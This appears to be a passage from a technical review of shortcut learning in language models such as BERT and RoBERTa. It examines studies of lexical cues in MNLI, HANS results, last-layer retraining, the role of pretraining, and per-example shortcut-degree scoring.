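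Reliance on an irrelevant cue is easy to test for, because a model that ignores the cue should give the same answer when the cue changes. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use this idea to correct for shortcuts in large language models. A second model rewrites the input with different values of the shortcut feature, and the method takes a weighted average of the predictions. They prove that the best predictor unaffected by the shortcut has this form. However, the right weights depend on the training distribution, and in general the trained model and unlabelled test examples are not enough to determine them.

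If a cue is necessary for determining the label, a model may be right to change its prediction when the cue changes. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the cue and changing the rest of the example so that the correct label changes. Román Jaimes did this for SNLI by having a language model rewrite premises. In one example, the hypothesis remains "The boys are outside", while the new premise puts their trampoline inside. ELECTRA-Small, a relative of BERT, was right on 89.4% of ordinary examples, but it got both the original and the rewritten version right in only 63.5% of pairs.

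The rewriting in this kind of test can introduce other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues compared two sets of non-entailed pairs with high word overlap. BERT classified 12.9% of the pairs in HANS correctly, but 82.5% of those that occur naturally in MNLI. The larger RoBERTa model got 56.2% and 93.6% right. HANS includes constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than the overlap cue.

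### Editing cues out of MNLI

UNMASK, the automated search by Ravuru and Srivastava, is the most direct attempt to compare the cues in a dataset with the cues that a model uses. It has four stages:

1. **Proposal.** GPT-4o reads small batches from 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short line of code that returns true or false for any example. On MNLI it proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the removal of duplicates and faulty code.
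2. **Association.** A statistical test checks whether each pattern goes with a label, and repeats the check on held-out examples. The odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it. The search keeps the ten patterns that score best on a mix of odds ratio, frequency and reliability.
3. **Screening.** Among counterexamples, the model must predict the cue's usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent.
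4. **Editing.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue but keep the correct label. The code confirms that the cue has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judges the label without being told what it should be. The cue counts as used if the probability of its usual label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited MNLI examples and found that 45 had kept their label. By these criteria, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. The table adds an LMI value for each cue, calculated from the frequencies that Ravuru and Srivastava report.

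| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | LMI | Edited examples | Average shift (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 0.062 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 0.049 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| More than two words shared | Entailment | 3.49 | 0.046 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 0.045 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
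| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 0.018 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 0.017 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 0.011 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 0.005 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
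| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 0.004 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 0.003 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The last row has the highest odds ratio, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as a case in which models do not use a cue despite its strong correlation with the label. The evidence for this is weak, so whether the two models use the cue remains open. The test had only 27 examples, and Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The average shift of −7.4 points is larger than the shifts for two of the cues that BERT is judged to use. Both models also passed the screening stage for this cue, which means they predicted contradiction too often when it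 was present.

The choice of statistic matters for these ten cues. The rank correlation between odds ratio and the size of the shift is about −0.3, so a higher odds ratio does not go with a larger effect. For LMI, the correlation is about 0.7. LMI also sorts the verdicts perfectly. The six cues with the highest LMI are the ones that both models use, and the cue with the lowest is the one that neither is shown to use. This fits the statistics view, but the number of edited examples sorts the verdicts just as well. Common cues have higher LMI, and they also give the test more examples with which to detect an effect. Ten cues, three of them versions of word overlap, are too few to separate the role of LMI from that of the number of examples.

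The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is harder to attribute to small samples. When the cue was "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, BERT showed a clear shift on the 78 edited examples, while RoBERTa showed almost no shift on the same examples. Both models had trained on the same dataset, so each feature's correlation with the label was the same for both.

The edits also make a positive result harder to interpret. They usually remove several cues at once, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each shift as an upper limit on a single cue's effect. GPT-4o also has to paraphrase heavily to reduce the number of shared words to two, and this would lower the confidence even of a model that compared meanings, if it did so imperfectly.

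Negation poses a different problem. In one example, the hypothesis denies that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version replaces "neither" and "nor" with "cannot", and "no one knows" with "unknown". This removes the listed negation words, but the sentence must still deny something to remain a contradiction. The shift therefore measures reliance on particular negation words rather than on negation in general.

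### Thirteen sentiment cues with no measured effect

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on two film review datasets, IMDB and SST-2, and found ten cues in each. Every cue was a group of words, such as "terrible" and "worst" or "superb" and "excellent". Their average odds ratio was about 5, higher than for most of the MNLI cues. Thirteen of the cues had enough examples for the editing test, and by the test's criteria BERT used none of them. The average shift was 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 on SST-2.

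Ravuru and Srivastava interpret this in two ways that do not fit together well. They argue that sentiment words correlate with the label because the words express what the task measures, which is a reason for a model to use them. But they also describe this correlation as one the model has learned to ignore.

The test cannot support the second reading, because each edit has to preserve the sentiment. If GPT-4o removes "terrible" from a negative review, other words must make the review equally negative. A classifier that only adds up a fixed score for each word may give nearly the same total after an edit replaces "a terrible film" with "a dreadful waste of time". The test would then indicate that the classifier does not use "terrible", even though the word's score counted toward the original total.

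Other results suggest that BERT does use this information. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied LEACE, a method that erases chosen features from a model's internal vectors, to the IMDB cues, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. LEACE can also remove much of what the vectors encode about sentiment, so the drop does not show how much any one word matters. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that when a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of the review.

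The results for CivilComments support the same conclusion. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any cue, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 percentage points. Insults express toxicity as directly as "terrible" expresses a negative opinion. One likely reason for the difference in effect is that, as Bastings and colleagues note, a single toxic phrase makes a comment toxic, while a review's label depends on its overall sentiment. An IMDB review averages 231 tokens, so it usually contains other evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

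The sentiment result is therefore not an example of a feature that correlates strongly with the label but that the model doesn't use. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, an edit that preserves the label can test whether a model relies on an irrelevant cue, but not whether it relies on words that help determine the label. The experiment also used only one training run of one model.

### The chance rate that the long-tail study needed

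The 2021 evidence for the statistics view has a related gap, because Du and colleagues did not report how often a top-ranked word would fall in the head of the LMI distribution by chance.

Zipf's law gives a rough estimate of that rate. Word frequencies approximately follow this law, under which the tenth most common word is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. In a vocabulary of 80,000 words, the most common 5% would then make up about three quarters of all text. Each label's head contains only words that lean towards that label. If a third of the common words lean towards each label, a random word would be in a given label's head about a quarter of the time, which is about the same as the 25.3% reported for the top-ranked word in MNLI. The true rate could be higher or lower, but the MNLI result might be no better than chance, and the FEVER result might be worse than chance.

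The figures for the second-ranked word also fit poorly with a strong preference for words in the head, since that preference should make the top-ranked word the most likely to be in the head. In MNLI, the top word was in the head for 25.3% of examples, and at least one of the top two was for 51.3%. So when the top word was outside the head, the second was inside it about 35% of the time, more often than the top word was overall. In FEVER, the corresponding figures are 18% for the second word and 10.8% for the top word.

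There is no random baseline here, such as the random ranking that Bastings and colleagues included in their comparison of attribution methods. Such a baseline would still not separate correlation from frequency. To do that, one would compare head words with equally common words that do not correlate with any label. If both received high scores equally often, the model would be responding to how common the words are, not how predictive they are. In a later study of Chinese question matching, Du, Yan and colleagues compared biased words with randomly chosen ones and found a clear difference.

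### How the three explanations fare

Word statistics explain why words with a high z shift a model's predictions on average, and they are consistent with the agreement between BERT's MNLI cues and LMI. They cannot explain why BERT and RoBERTa respond differently to the same cue after training on the same data. They also do not cover cases like Eisenstein's, in which a model needs features that do not correlate with the label on their own.

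Simplicity bias can explain why Hermann and colleagues' networks use equally predictive features unequally, if the easier feature counts as the simpler one. It also partly fits RoBERTa's results, since RoBERTa responds to a simple cue, a negation word in the hypothesis, but not to three cues that combine particular words in both sentences. But BERT responds to all four, even though both models were trained by gradient descent. GPT-3 also tends to use sentiment over punctuation, which is the reverse of what one would expect if simplicity meant how little of the text a rule uses.

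The pretraining view explains these differences best. RoBERTa's longer pretraining may have made the relation between two sentences easier to extract, so that it relies less on the weaker cues. GPT-3 may use sentiment over other features because learning to predict text made sentiment easy to extract. But these explanations were proposed after the results were known. Nobody has measured how many bits it takes to extract the ten MNLI cues from BERT and from RoBERTa. Those measurements would show whether extractability predicts which cues each model uses better than LMI does.

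Longer pretraining also does not reduce reliance on every cue. On CivilComments, removing religious keywords lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43.0 points in BERT and 42.6 in RoBERTa. The two models' results were also nearly the same for racial and ethnic terms.

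## Whether task-relevant features catch up with more training or better pretraining

A model that learns a shortcut feature first may learn the task-relevant feature later or never. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of the XOR problem allows both outcomes, depending on how rare counterexamples are. For language models, the evidence comes from experiments. Some measure whether a model's predictions improve on OOD tests, and others check whether its internal vectors contain the task-relevant feature.

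### Longer fine-tuning

When BERT is fine-tuned on MNLI, its accuracy on ordinary test data usually stops rising within three or four epochs, so training often ends there. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained for 20 epochs. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off around epoch 3, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until around epoch 10. BERT averaged 62.5% on HANS over five runs, compared with 53.8% in earlier work, although its accuracy on MNLI was only half a point higher.

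Tu and colleagues traced the gain to counterexamples, training pairs that are not entailments even though at least 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. The loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, longer than the average loss did. Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind also rose until about epoch 10, so the model was not just memorising the training pairs.

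Longer training did not help a network without pretraining. The table gives accuracy on ordinary and OOD tests. PAWS is an OOD test for a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base with random starting weights | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
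| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

The network with random starting weights was trained on the same counterexamples for just as long, but its accuracy on HANS stayed at chance. Pretraining therefore seems to help a model generalise from counterexamples.

To test this, Tu and colleagues removed counterexamples from the training data, starting with the non-entailment pairs that had the highest word overlap, and fine-tuned the models again. Accuracy on HANS fell as they deleted more pairs, but deleting the same number of random examples made no difference. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most pretrained models were close to chance, though RoBERTa-large did slightly better.

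That 6.4% amounts to about 25,000 pairs. Tu and colleagues counted only 727 pairs in MNLI that are not entailments but whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 261, perhaps because they matched words differently. So the models probably also learned from many pairs with partial overlap.

On PAWS, the task-relevant feature did not catch up. No model scored above 43%, and larger models and more pretraining barely helped. The training set, 364,000 question pairs from Quora, has only 247 pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning. An example of this kind of pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

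Tu and colleagues then trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each OOD test. The models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but on PAWS they improved slowly and struggled to reach 90%. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, versus 9.2 in HANS) and have more complex grammar. The number of counterexamples a model needs thus depends on how hard the task-relevant feature is to learn, as Lovering and colleagues also found in their controlled experiments.

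### One hundred runs of the same model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. After three epochs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples.

On HANS, the models differed mostly in one of six categories, where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise and is not entailed. Accuracy there ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs that swap the subject and object, as in the lawyer and judge example, it ranged from 0% to 66%. The earlier result of 0% on such pairs was therefore at the low end of BERT's range after standard fine-tuning.

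This variation complicates all three explanations of shortcut learning. Every run had the same word statistics, the same optimiser and the same features available from pretraining, yet some runs relied on word overlap almost completely, while others often got these pairs right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many solutions that fit the data about equally well. The explanations may still predict which features a model uses on average, but not how much a particular run will rely on them.

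Variation between runs also matters for judging the effect of longer training. The category that varied most makes up a sixth of HANS, so its 50-point range corresponds to about eight points in the overall score, nearly as much as the gain from 20 epochs. Tu and colleagues averaged over five runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but a comparison between two single runs would be weak evidence.

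A model can also come to favor a task-relevant rule during training and then follow it less often later. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?". A model that uses the shortcut of moving the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?". In every question example in training, the correct rule and the shortcut both gave the right answer.

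The outcome depended on a second task, in which the models copied statements. When none of these statements had a clause inside the main clause, like "who doesn't sing", all 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule. When every statement had one, most runs learned it. With a mixture of the two types, runs were often unstable, and their accuracy on the OOD test swung up and down over 300,000 training steps. Runs that stabilized ended at either 0% or 100% on that test. Every run had perfect accuracy on ordinary examples, so that accuracy didn't show which rule a model was following.

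### Refitting only the output layer

A low score on an OOD test does not prove that a network has failed to learn the task-relevant feature, since the output layer may simply give that feature too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced Deep Feature Reweighting, which separates these two possibilities:

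1. Train the whole network as usual.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the output layer.
3. Take a small set of examples that were not in the training data, with equally many from each combination of label and shortcut feature. In this set, the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
4. Train a new output layer on the encoder's vectors for these examples.

If worst-group accuracy rises, the encoder must already have contained useful information that the old output layer underused.

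Kirichenko and colleagues first tested refitting the output layer on image networks. Shah and colleagues had trained networks on images of a digit above a vehicle. When both always predicted the label, the networks relied entirely on the digit and ignored the vehicle. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment but added counterexamples, in which the digit did not match the label. A refitted output layer could identify the vehicle almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone when the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, but not when it always matched. In this experiment, a few counterexamples were enough for the network to learn the task-relevant feature, even if it used that feature too little in its own predictions.

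With photos of birds, much of the task-relevant information came from pretraining. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) refitted the output layer of a network that had been pretrained to classify everyday images but not fine-tuned on the bird dataset. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% for a network that had also been fine-tuned on the birds. A successful refit therefore shows that a feature is available, but not that the network learned it during fine-tuning.

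Three studies refitted BERT's output layer on text. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after.

| Dataset | Study | Original output layer | Refitted output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Kirichenko and colleagues | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| MNLI | Izmailov and colleagues | 67.5% | 72.6% |
| MNLI | Ravuru and Srivastava | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| CivilComments | Kirichenko and colleagues | 55.6% | 70.1% |
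| CivilComments, four groups | Izmailov and colleagues | 61.0% | 78.8% |
| CivilComments | Ravuru and Srivastava | 59.0% | 71.8% |

Izmailov and colleagues also refitted BERT at different points in training. Accuracy after refitting came close to its final value within five epochs and then stayed about the same. Performance on HANS, by contrast, improved up to epoch 10. The results may differ because the MNLI groups are based on negation words, while HANS tests for reliance on word overlap. BERT may learn what it needs to handle negation within a few epochs but take longer to learn who did what to whom.

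They then compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss on the worst group. Group DRO reached 73.5% on MNLI without refitting. After refitting, the two models were almost equal, at 72.6% for ordinary training and 73.3% for group DRO. Group DRO had mainly improved how the output layer weighted the features, not the features themselves.

### Why refitting works on CivilComments and can fail on MNLI

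The CivilComments gains may not be strong evidence that BERT learns to recognise toxicity but relies too much on mentions of identities, because much of the improvement may have another cause. In Ravuru and Srivastava's runs, BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians. A model that treated every mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity would classify these comments correctly, so that shortcut cannot explain BERT's errors on them.

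A more likely cause is that only about 11% of the training comments are toxic, which pushes the model towards answering "non-toxic". Balancing the groups also balances the two labels and so removes this tendency. Izmailov and colleagues tested a method that weights both labels equally in training and uses no information about identities. With training stopped at the best point, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, the same as after refitting. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment, refitting also lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%, as expected if the model now labelled more comments as toxic.

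MNLI's three labels are about equally common, so balancing them cannot explain the gains in the two earlier studies. Those gains are therefore better evidence that BERT had learned useful features but underused them.

Ravuru and Srivastava got the opposite result on MNLI. Refitting lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and did not make it more robust. The drop in worst-group accuracy is imprecise because the worst group has only 87 test pairs, but it still amounts to about 21 more errors per run. They argue that MNLI's shortcuts are spread over all three labels, which leaves too little room to correct them when the encoder is frozen. Their argument does not explain why the two earlier studies succeeded with the same model and dataset.

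The choice of examples for refitting may explain it better. Ravuru and Srivastava built their balanced groups from the training set, using the cues their search had found. Kirichenko and colleagues used held-out examples and report that reusing training data works much less well. A network that has memorised its training counterexamples already labels them correctly, so refitting on them does little to improve how it handles new ones. The same procedure could still succeed on CivilComments, because correcting for the rarity of toxic comments does not require new examples.

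The contrast therefore does not prove that BERT lacks task-relevant features on MNLI, but there is some evidence that it lacks them in the case of word overlap. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a refit that followed Kirichenko and colleagues' recipe more closely, again with training examples. BERT then scored between 50.1% and 52.9% on HANS in three runs, no better than before.

The structure of the task may be the reason. Comparing roles across two sentences is an XOR problem, which the output layer cannot solve by adding up weighted information about the separate roles. A new output layer can use the comparison only if the encoder has already made it.

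On MNLI, editing the cues out with GPT-4o also changed BERT's predictions 62% less on average after refitting. However, the model had become less accurate, so its probabilities may have become less sensitive to the text in general, including both shortcuts and task-relevant features.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) also casts doubt on the idea that the output layer is the main problem. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided image networks into six blocks of layers, then trained some blocks on images with a shortcut and the others on images without one to measure how much each block contributed to the errors.

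No single block accounted for the whole effect. Early layers mostly encoded the shortcut, while deeper layers mostly lost information about the task-relevant feature. The pattern varied with the dataset and the architecture. The shortcuts were right in at least 15 of every 16 training images, so the results may not apply to weaker shortcuts, and the study did not test language models. If BERT loses information in the same way, refitting can restore only part of the information lost in ordinary training.

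### BERT and RoBERTa

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pretrained it on about ten times as much text. After ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava's RoBERTa models averaged 74.5% on HANS, compared with 52.4% for their BERT models. The table breaks down the results for pairs that are not entailments.

| Type of pair | Example of a false inference | BERT | RoBERTa |
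|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Consecutive words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| A complete clause from the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 5.3% | 40.7% |

RoBERTa had largely learned to track roles, but it still gave the wrong answer for most pairs of the other two types. Better pretraining reduced its reliance on word overlap without removing it.

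The 22-point gap between BERT and RoBERTa probably overstates the effect of pretraining. Ravuru and Srivastava trained both for up to five epochs but used larger batches for BERT, so by their listed settings BERT got at most about 1,900 updates and RoBERTa about 4,400. Tu and colleagues used the same batch size for both base models, giving each about 12,000 updates per epoch, and found a gap of only 12 points. RoBERTa scored almost the same in both studies, while BERT scored ten points higher with longer training. BERT can therefore make up part of the difference during fine-tuning.

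On CivilComments, RoBERTa had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT (55.7% against 59.0%). Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that more strongly pretrained models absorb demographic shortcuts more deeply. The scores alone do not establish this, since a stronger tendency to answer "non-toxic" would also lower worst-group accuracy. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed identity terms from comments, the two models' predictions changed by nearly the same amount. After refitting, the models also scored about the same, with 72.1% for RoBERTa and 71.8% for BERT.

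### What pretraining can and cannot fix

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) argues for a rule of thumb that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its training data but does not correct biases within that data. The different results on HANS and CivilComments fit this rule.

They prove a version of this for logistic regression. Suppose a model's output is a·s + b·c, where s is the shortcut feature and c is the task-relevant one. If s and c are equal in every training example, gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays constant. Which feature gets the larger weight then depends entirely on the starting weights, which pretraining can set. If the data also contain examples in which s and c differ, the data determine both weights regardless of where they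 started.

The theorem requires that the loss has a minimum and that training reaches it. BERT is far more flexible than logistic regression and trains for only a few epochs, so its starting weights could still matter when the data contain counterexamples.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on images. They measured how much better pretrained models did on a changed test set than models trained from scratch that had the same accuracy on an unchanged one. In one experiment, they gave the training images a colour tint that predicted the label, then tested the models on images where the tint no longer predicted it. Pretraining added almost no robustness. It helped considerably when the test images were upside down or had a tint absent from training.

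On satellite images, they also compared pretraining with refitting the output layer. The two methods corrected mostly different errors, and a model that used both corrected most of the errors that either one did. Another experiment tested recognising blond hair in photos where gender was the shortcut. A pretrained model fine-tuned on the full dataset was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on just 64 photos instead made it accurate and robust. These photos included edited copies with a different hair colour, which removed the correlation between hair colour and gender.

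The distinction explains several results for language models. Warstadt and colleagues found that more pretraining shifts a model's preference towards linguistic features. This fits, because without counterexamples, only the model's starting point can make it prefer one feature over the other. HANS also mostly tests extrapolation, because MNLI has few pairs like those in HANS. In CivilComments, however, a third of the training comments mention an identity and are not toxic, so the model has seen plenty of examples from this group, and more pretraining does not change how often they occur.

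On MNLI's negation groups, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 71.3% and BERT's was 62.1%, which fits the rule of thumb less well. All of these groups occur in the training data, so the rule predicts little benefit beyond RoBERTa's higher overall accuracy. The difference is only about eight of the 87 pairs in the worst group, but it may mean that rare groups act more like new inputs than like a bias in familiar ones. That would agree with Tu and colleagues' finding that pretraining helps models learn from a small number of counterexamples.

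### Larger language models

The models in these text experiments are small, and even BERT-large has only 340 million parameters. Larger models have had much more pretraining, but their answers can still change when an irrelevant feature changes. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patient had a certain disease. They asked about each summary twice, changing only the patient's gender in the prompt. For 16 diseases where they considered gender irrelevant to the diagnosis, the answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. The rate was highest for hypertension, and it was 35.1% for diabetes.

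At least one answer in each inconsistent pair must be wrong, so this is direct evidence that the model's predictions depend on an irrelevant feature. It doesn't show which features the model learned first. Sakib and colleagues prompted the model without fine-tuning it on labelled summaries, so the dependence on gender must come from its earlier training. Some of the changed answers may reflect a general sensitivity to wording rather than an association between gender and disease.

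They tested their correction method on two other models of about the same size, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They also cite a 2024 study of GPT-4, a frontier model when it came out in 2023. Changing only a patient's gender or race affected GPT-4's ability to rank the correct diagnosis first in 37% of cases. None of these results cover the strongest models of 2026.

Many current models also train on people's preferences between answers, and these data contain possible shortcuts too. Ravuru and Srivastava searched for them in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score answers. In its safety questions, the odds that an answer was the preferred one were about 25 times as high if it contained an apology. In its mathematics questions, they were about 23 times as high if it contained the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step". Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any model on these cues,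 so their results don't show whether a model trained on preferences would learn the cues before it learned to judge safety or correctness.

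## Scoring each example's shortcut degree and softening its training target

Du and colleagues concluded that models respond most to words with high LMI and learn examples containing those words early. They combined these two observations into the shortcut degree, a score for each training example, and used it to train a second model with less reward for confident answers on high-scoring examples. They also treat the method's success as support for the word-statistics view, which makes it important to know what the score measures.

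### How the score works

The score compares two copies of the same fine-tuned model, one saved after the first epoch and one from the end of training. For each copy, integrated gradients gives every word in a training example a number for its importance. Du and colleagues then compute two quantities:

- The head match, u, is 1 if either of the two most important words is in the head (the top 5% of words by LMI), and 0 otherwise.
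- The stability, v, is the cosine similarity between the word importances in the two copies. If the copies predict different labels, v is 0.

If g₁(t) is the importance of word t after the first epoch and g(t) is its importance at the end, the cosine similarity is

v = Σ_t g₁(t) · g(t) / ( √Σ_t g₁(t)² · √Σ_t g(t)² )

This equals 1 when both copies divide importance among the words in the same proportions. The shortcut degree, b, is the sum of u and v, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Du and colleagues do not give a formula for the rescaling. Since u and v each lie between 0 and 1, the simplest choice is their average, b = (u + v)/2.

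Two invented sentence pairs show how this works. The table lists the importance of each word in order, starting with the premise.

| Premise and hypothesis | After the first epoch | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| "Sales rose", "Sales never rose" | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.8, 0.4 |
| "Ferries sank", "Boats went down" | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |

In the sales example, the most important word at the end of training is "never", which is in the head, so u is 1. The importances barely change during training, so v is high, at 0.88 / (0.954 × 0.954), or about 0.97. The shortcut degree is (1 + 0.97)/2, or about 0.98.

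In the ferry example, the most important words for the final copy are "sank" and "boats". If neither is in the head, u is 0. The model has shifted towards the premise, and v is 0.67 / (0.906 × 1.015), or about 0.73. The shortcut degree is then about 0.36. If the early copy had predicted "neutral" and the final copy "entailment", v and the shortcut degree would both be 0.

### What the score can mistake for a shortcut

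The main problem with the score is that it doesn't distinguish shortcuts from words that are necessary for the right answer. In the sales example, "never" is what makes the hypothesis contradict the premise, so a model that understood both sentences perfectly would also give it a lot of weight. If the model did so from the first epoch, the example would get nearly the highest possible score, because the score measures whether a model settles early on a common word linked to the label.

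The head match has a large effect because it is binary: b is at least 0.5 with a match and at most 0.5 without one. About half of the MNLI examples have a match, but only about a quarter of the FEVER examples do, so most FEVER examples fall in the lower half of the scale despite the dataset's strong cues.

The 5% cutoff is also arbitrary. It depends on a word's rank, so the head always contains 5% of the vocabulary, even in a dataset where no word predicts the label. In a vocabulary of 80,000 words, the head for each label would contain 4,000 words, and the lowest-ranked word among them would count as much as "not". Du and colleagues do not report results for other cutoffs.

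Stability has a different weakness, which is that even unrelated lists of importances tend to have a fairly high cosine similarity, because importances are never negative. For two long lists of independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cosine would be about 0.75. Much of the variation in v may therefore come from the rule that sets it to 0 when the predictions differ. To that extent, v reflects whether the model's prediction after one epoch matches its final one, and a match may just mean that the example is easy.

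Both quantities depend on integrated gradients identifying the right words. Du and colleagues compute importance only through the LSTM classification head, which reads BERT's output vectors. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, this type of integrated gradients was less accurate in an LSTM when the shortcut had two planted tokens instead of one. With two, the two highest-ranked words included 66% to 93% of the planted tokens in the LSTM, depending on the dataset and the shortcut, and 31% to 58% in BERT.

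A high score for a position in BERT's output also doesn't mean the word at that position matters by itself. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each of BERT's vectors. In the last layer, the median contribution of a token to the vector at its own position was 10.7%, and at 30% of positions another token contributed more. A simple linear mapping could still recover 93% of the tokens from their vectors. But the vector for "never" may also carry information about the premise, and a model that uses this information to compare the sentences would seem to rely on "never" alone.

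Du and colleagues froze BERT's encoder during the first epoch, so the early copy uses vectors from the original pretrained model, while the final copy uses vectors that fine-tuning has changed. A low v could therefore mean that the model began to use other words, or that the encoder moved the same information to other positions.

### Scores from a bias-only model and from early mistakes

One more direct way to score examples is to train a bias-only model, a classifier that receives only the shortcut feature. For HANS, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) used a linear classifier whose inputs describe word overlap, such as the percentage of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) scored each example by the probability that a bias-only model assigns to the correct label.

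This kind of score needs no attribution method, but someone has to identify the shortcut first. Du and colleagues present their score as a way to avoid this step. Their score still assumes that shortcuts are single words, and word overlap doesn't depend on a particular word that could appear in the head.

A bias-only score also shows only that an example can be solved with the shortcut. The main model may solve it another way. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on MNLI and FEVER by comparing an ordinary BERT model with two weaker models, one that saw only the hypothesis or claim and one that was a very small BERT. For each example that BERT and the weaker model both classified correctly, they deleted one token at a time to see which tokens each model depended on. They calibrated the comparison on 1,000 examples that human annotators had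 judged.

BERT used clearly different evidence from the weaker model in about a third of these examples, and in about half when compared with the small BERT on FEVER. In one MNLI contradiction, the hypothesis-only model relied mostly on "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. On FEVER, the evidence differed most often for supported claims and least often for refuted ones, where BERT mostly used the same cues as the weaker model. Amirkhani and Pilehvar caution that different evidence is not always better, because BERT may be using another shortcut.

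Researchers can also build a weak model without knowing the shortcut. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained a copy of BERT on a small random sample of the data for several epochs, then scored each remaining example by the copy's confidence in the correct label. They expected a model with so little training to have learned mainly shortcuts.

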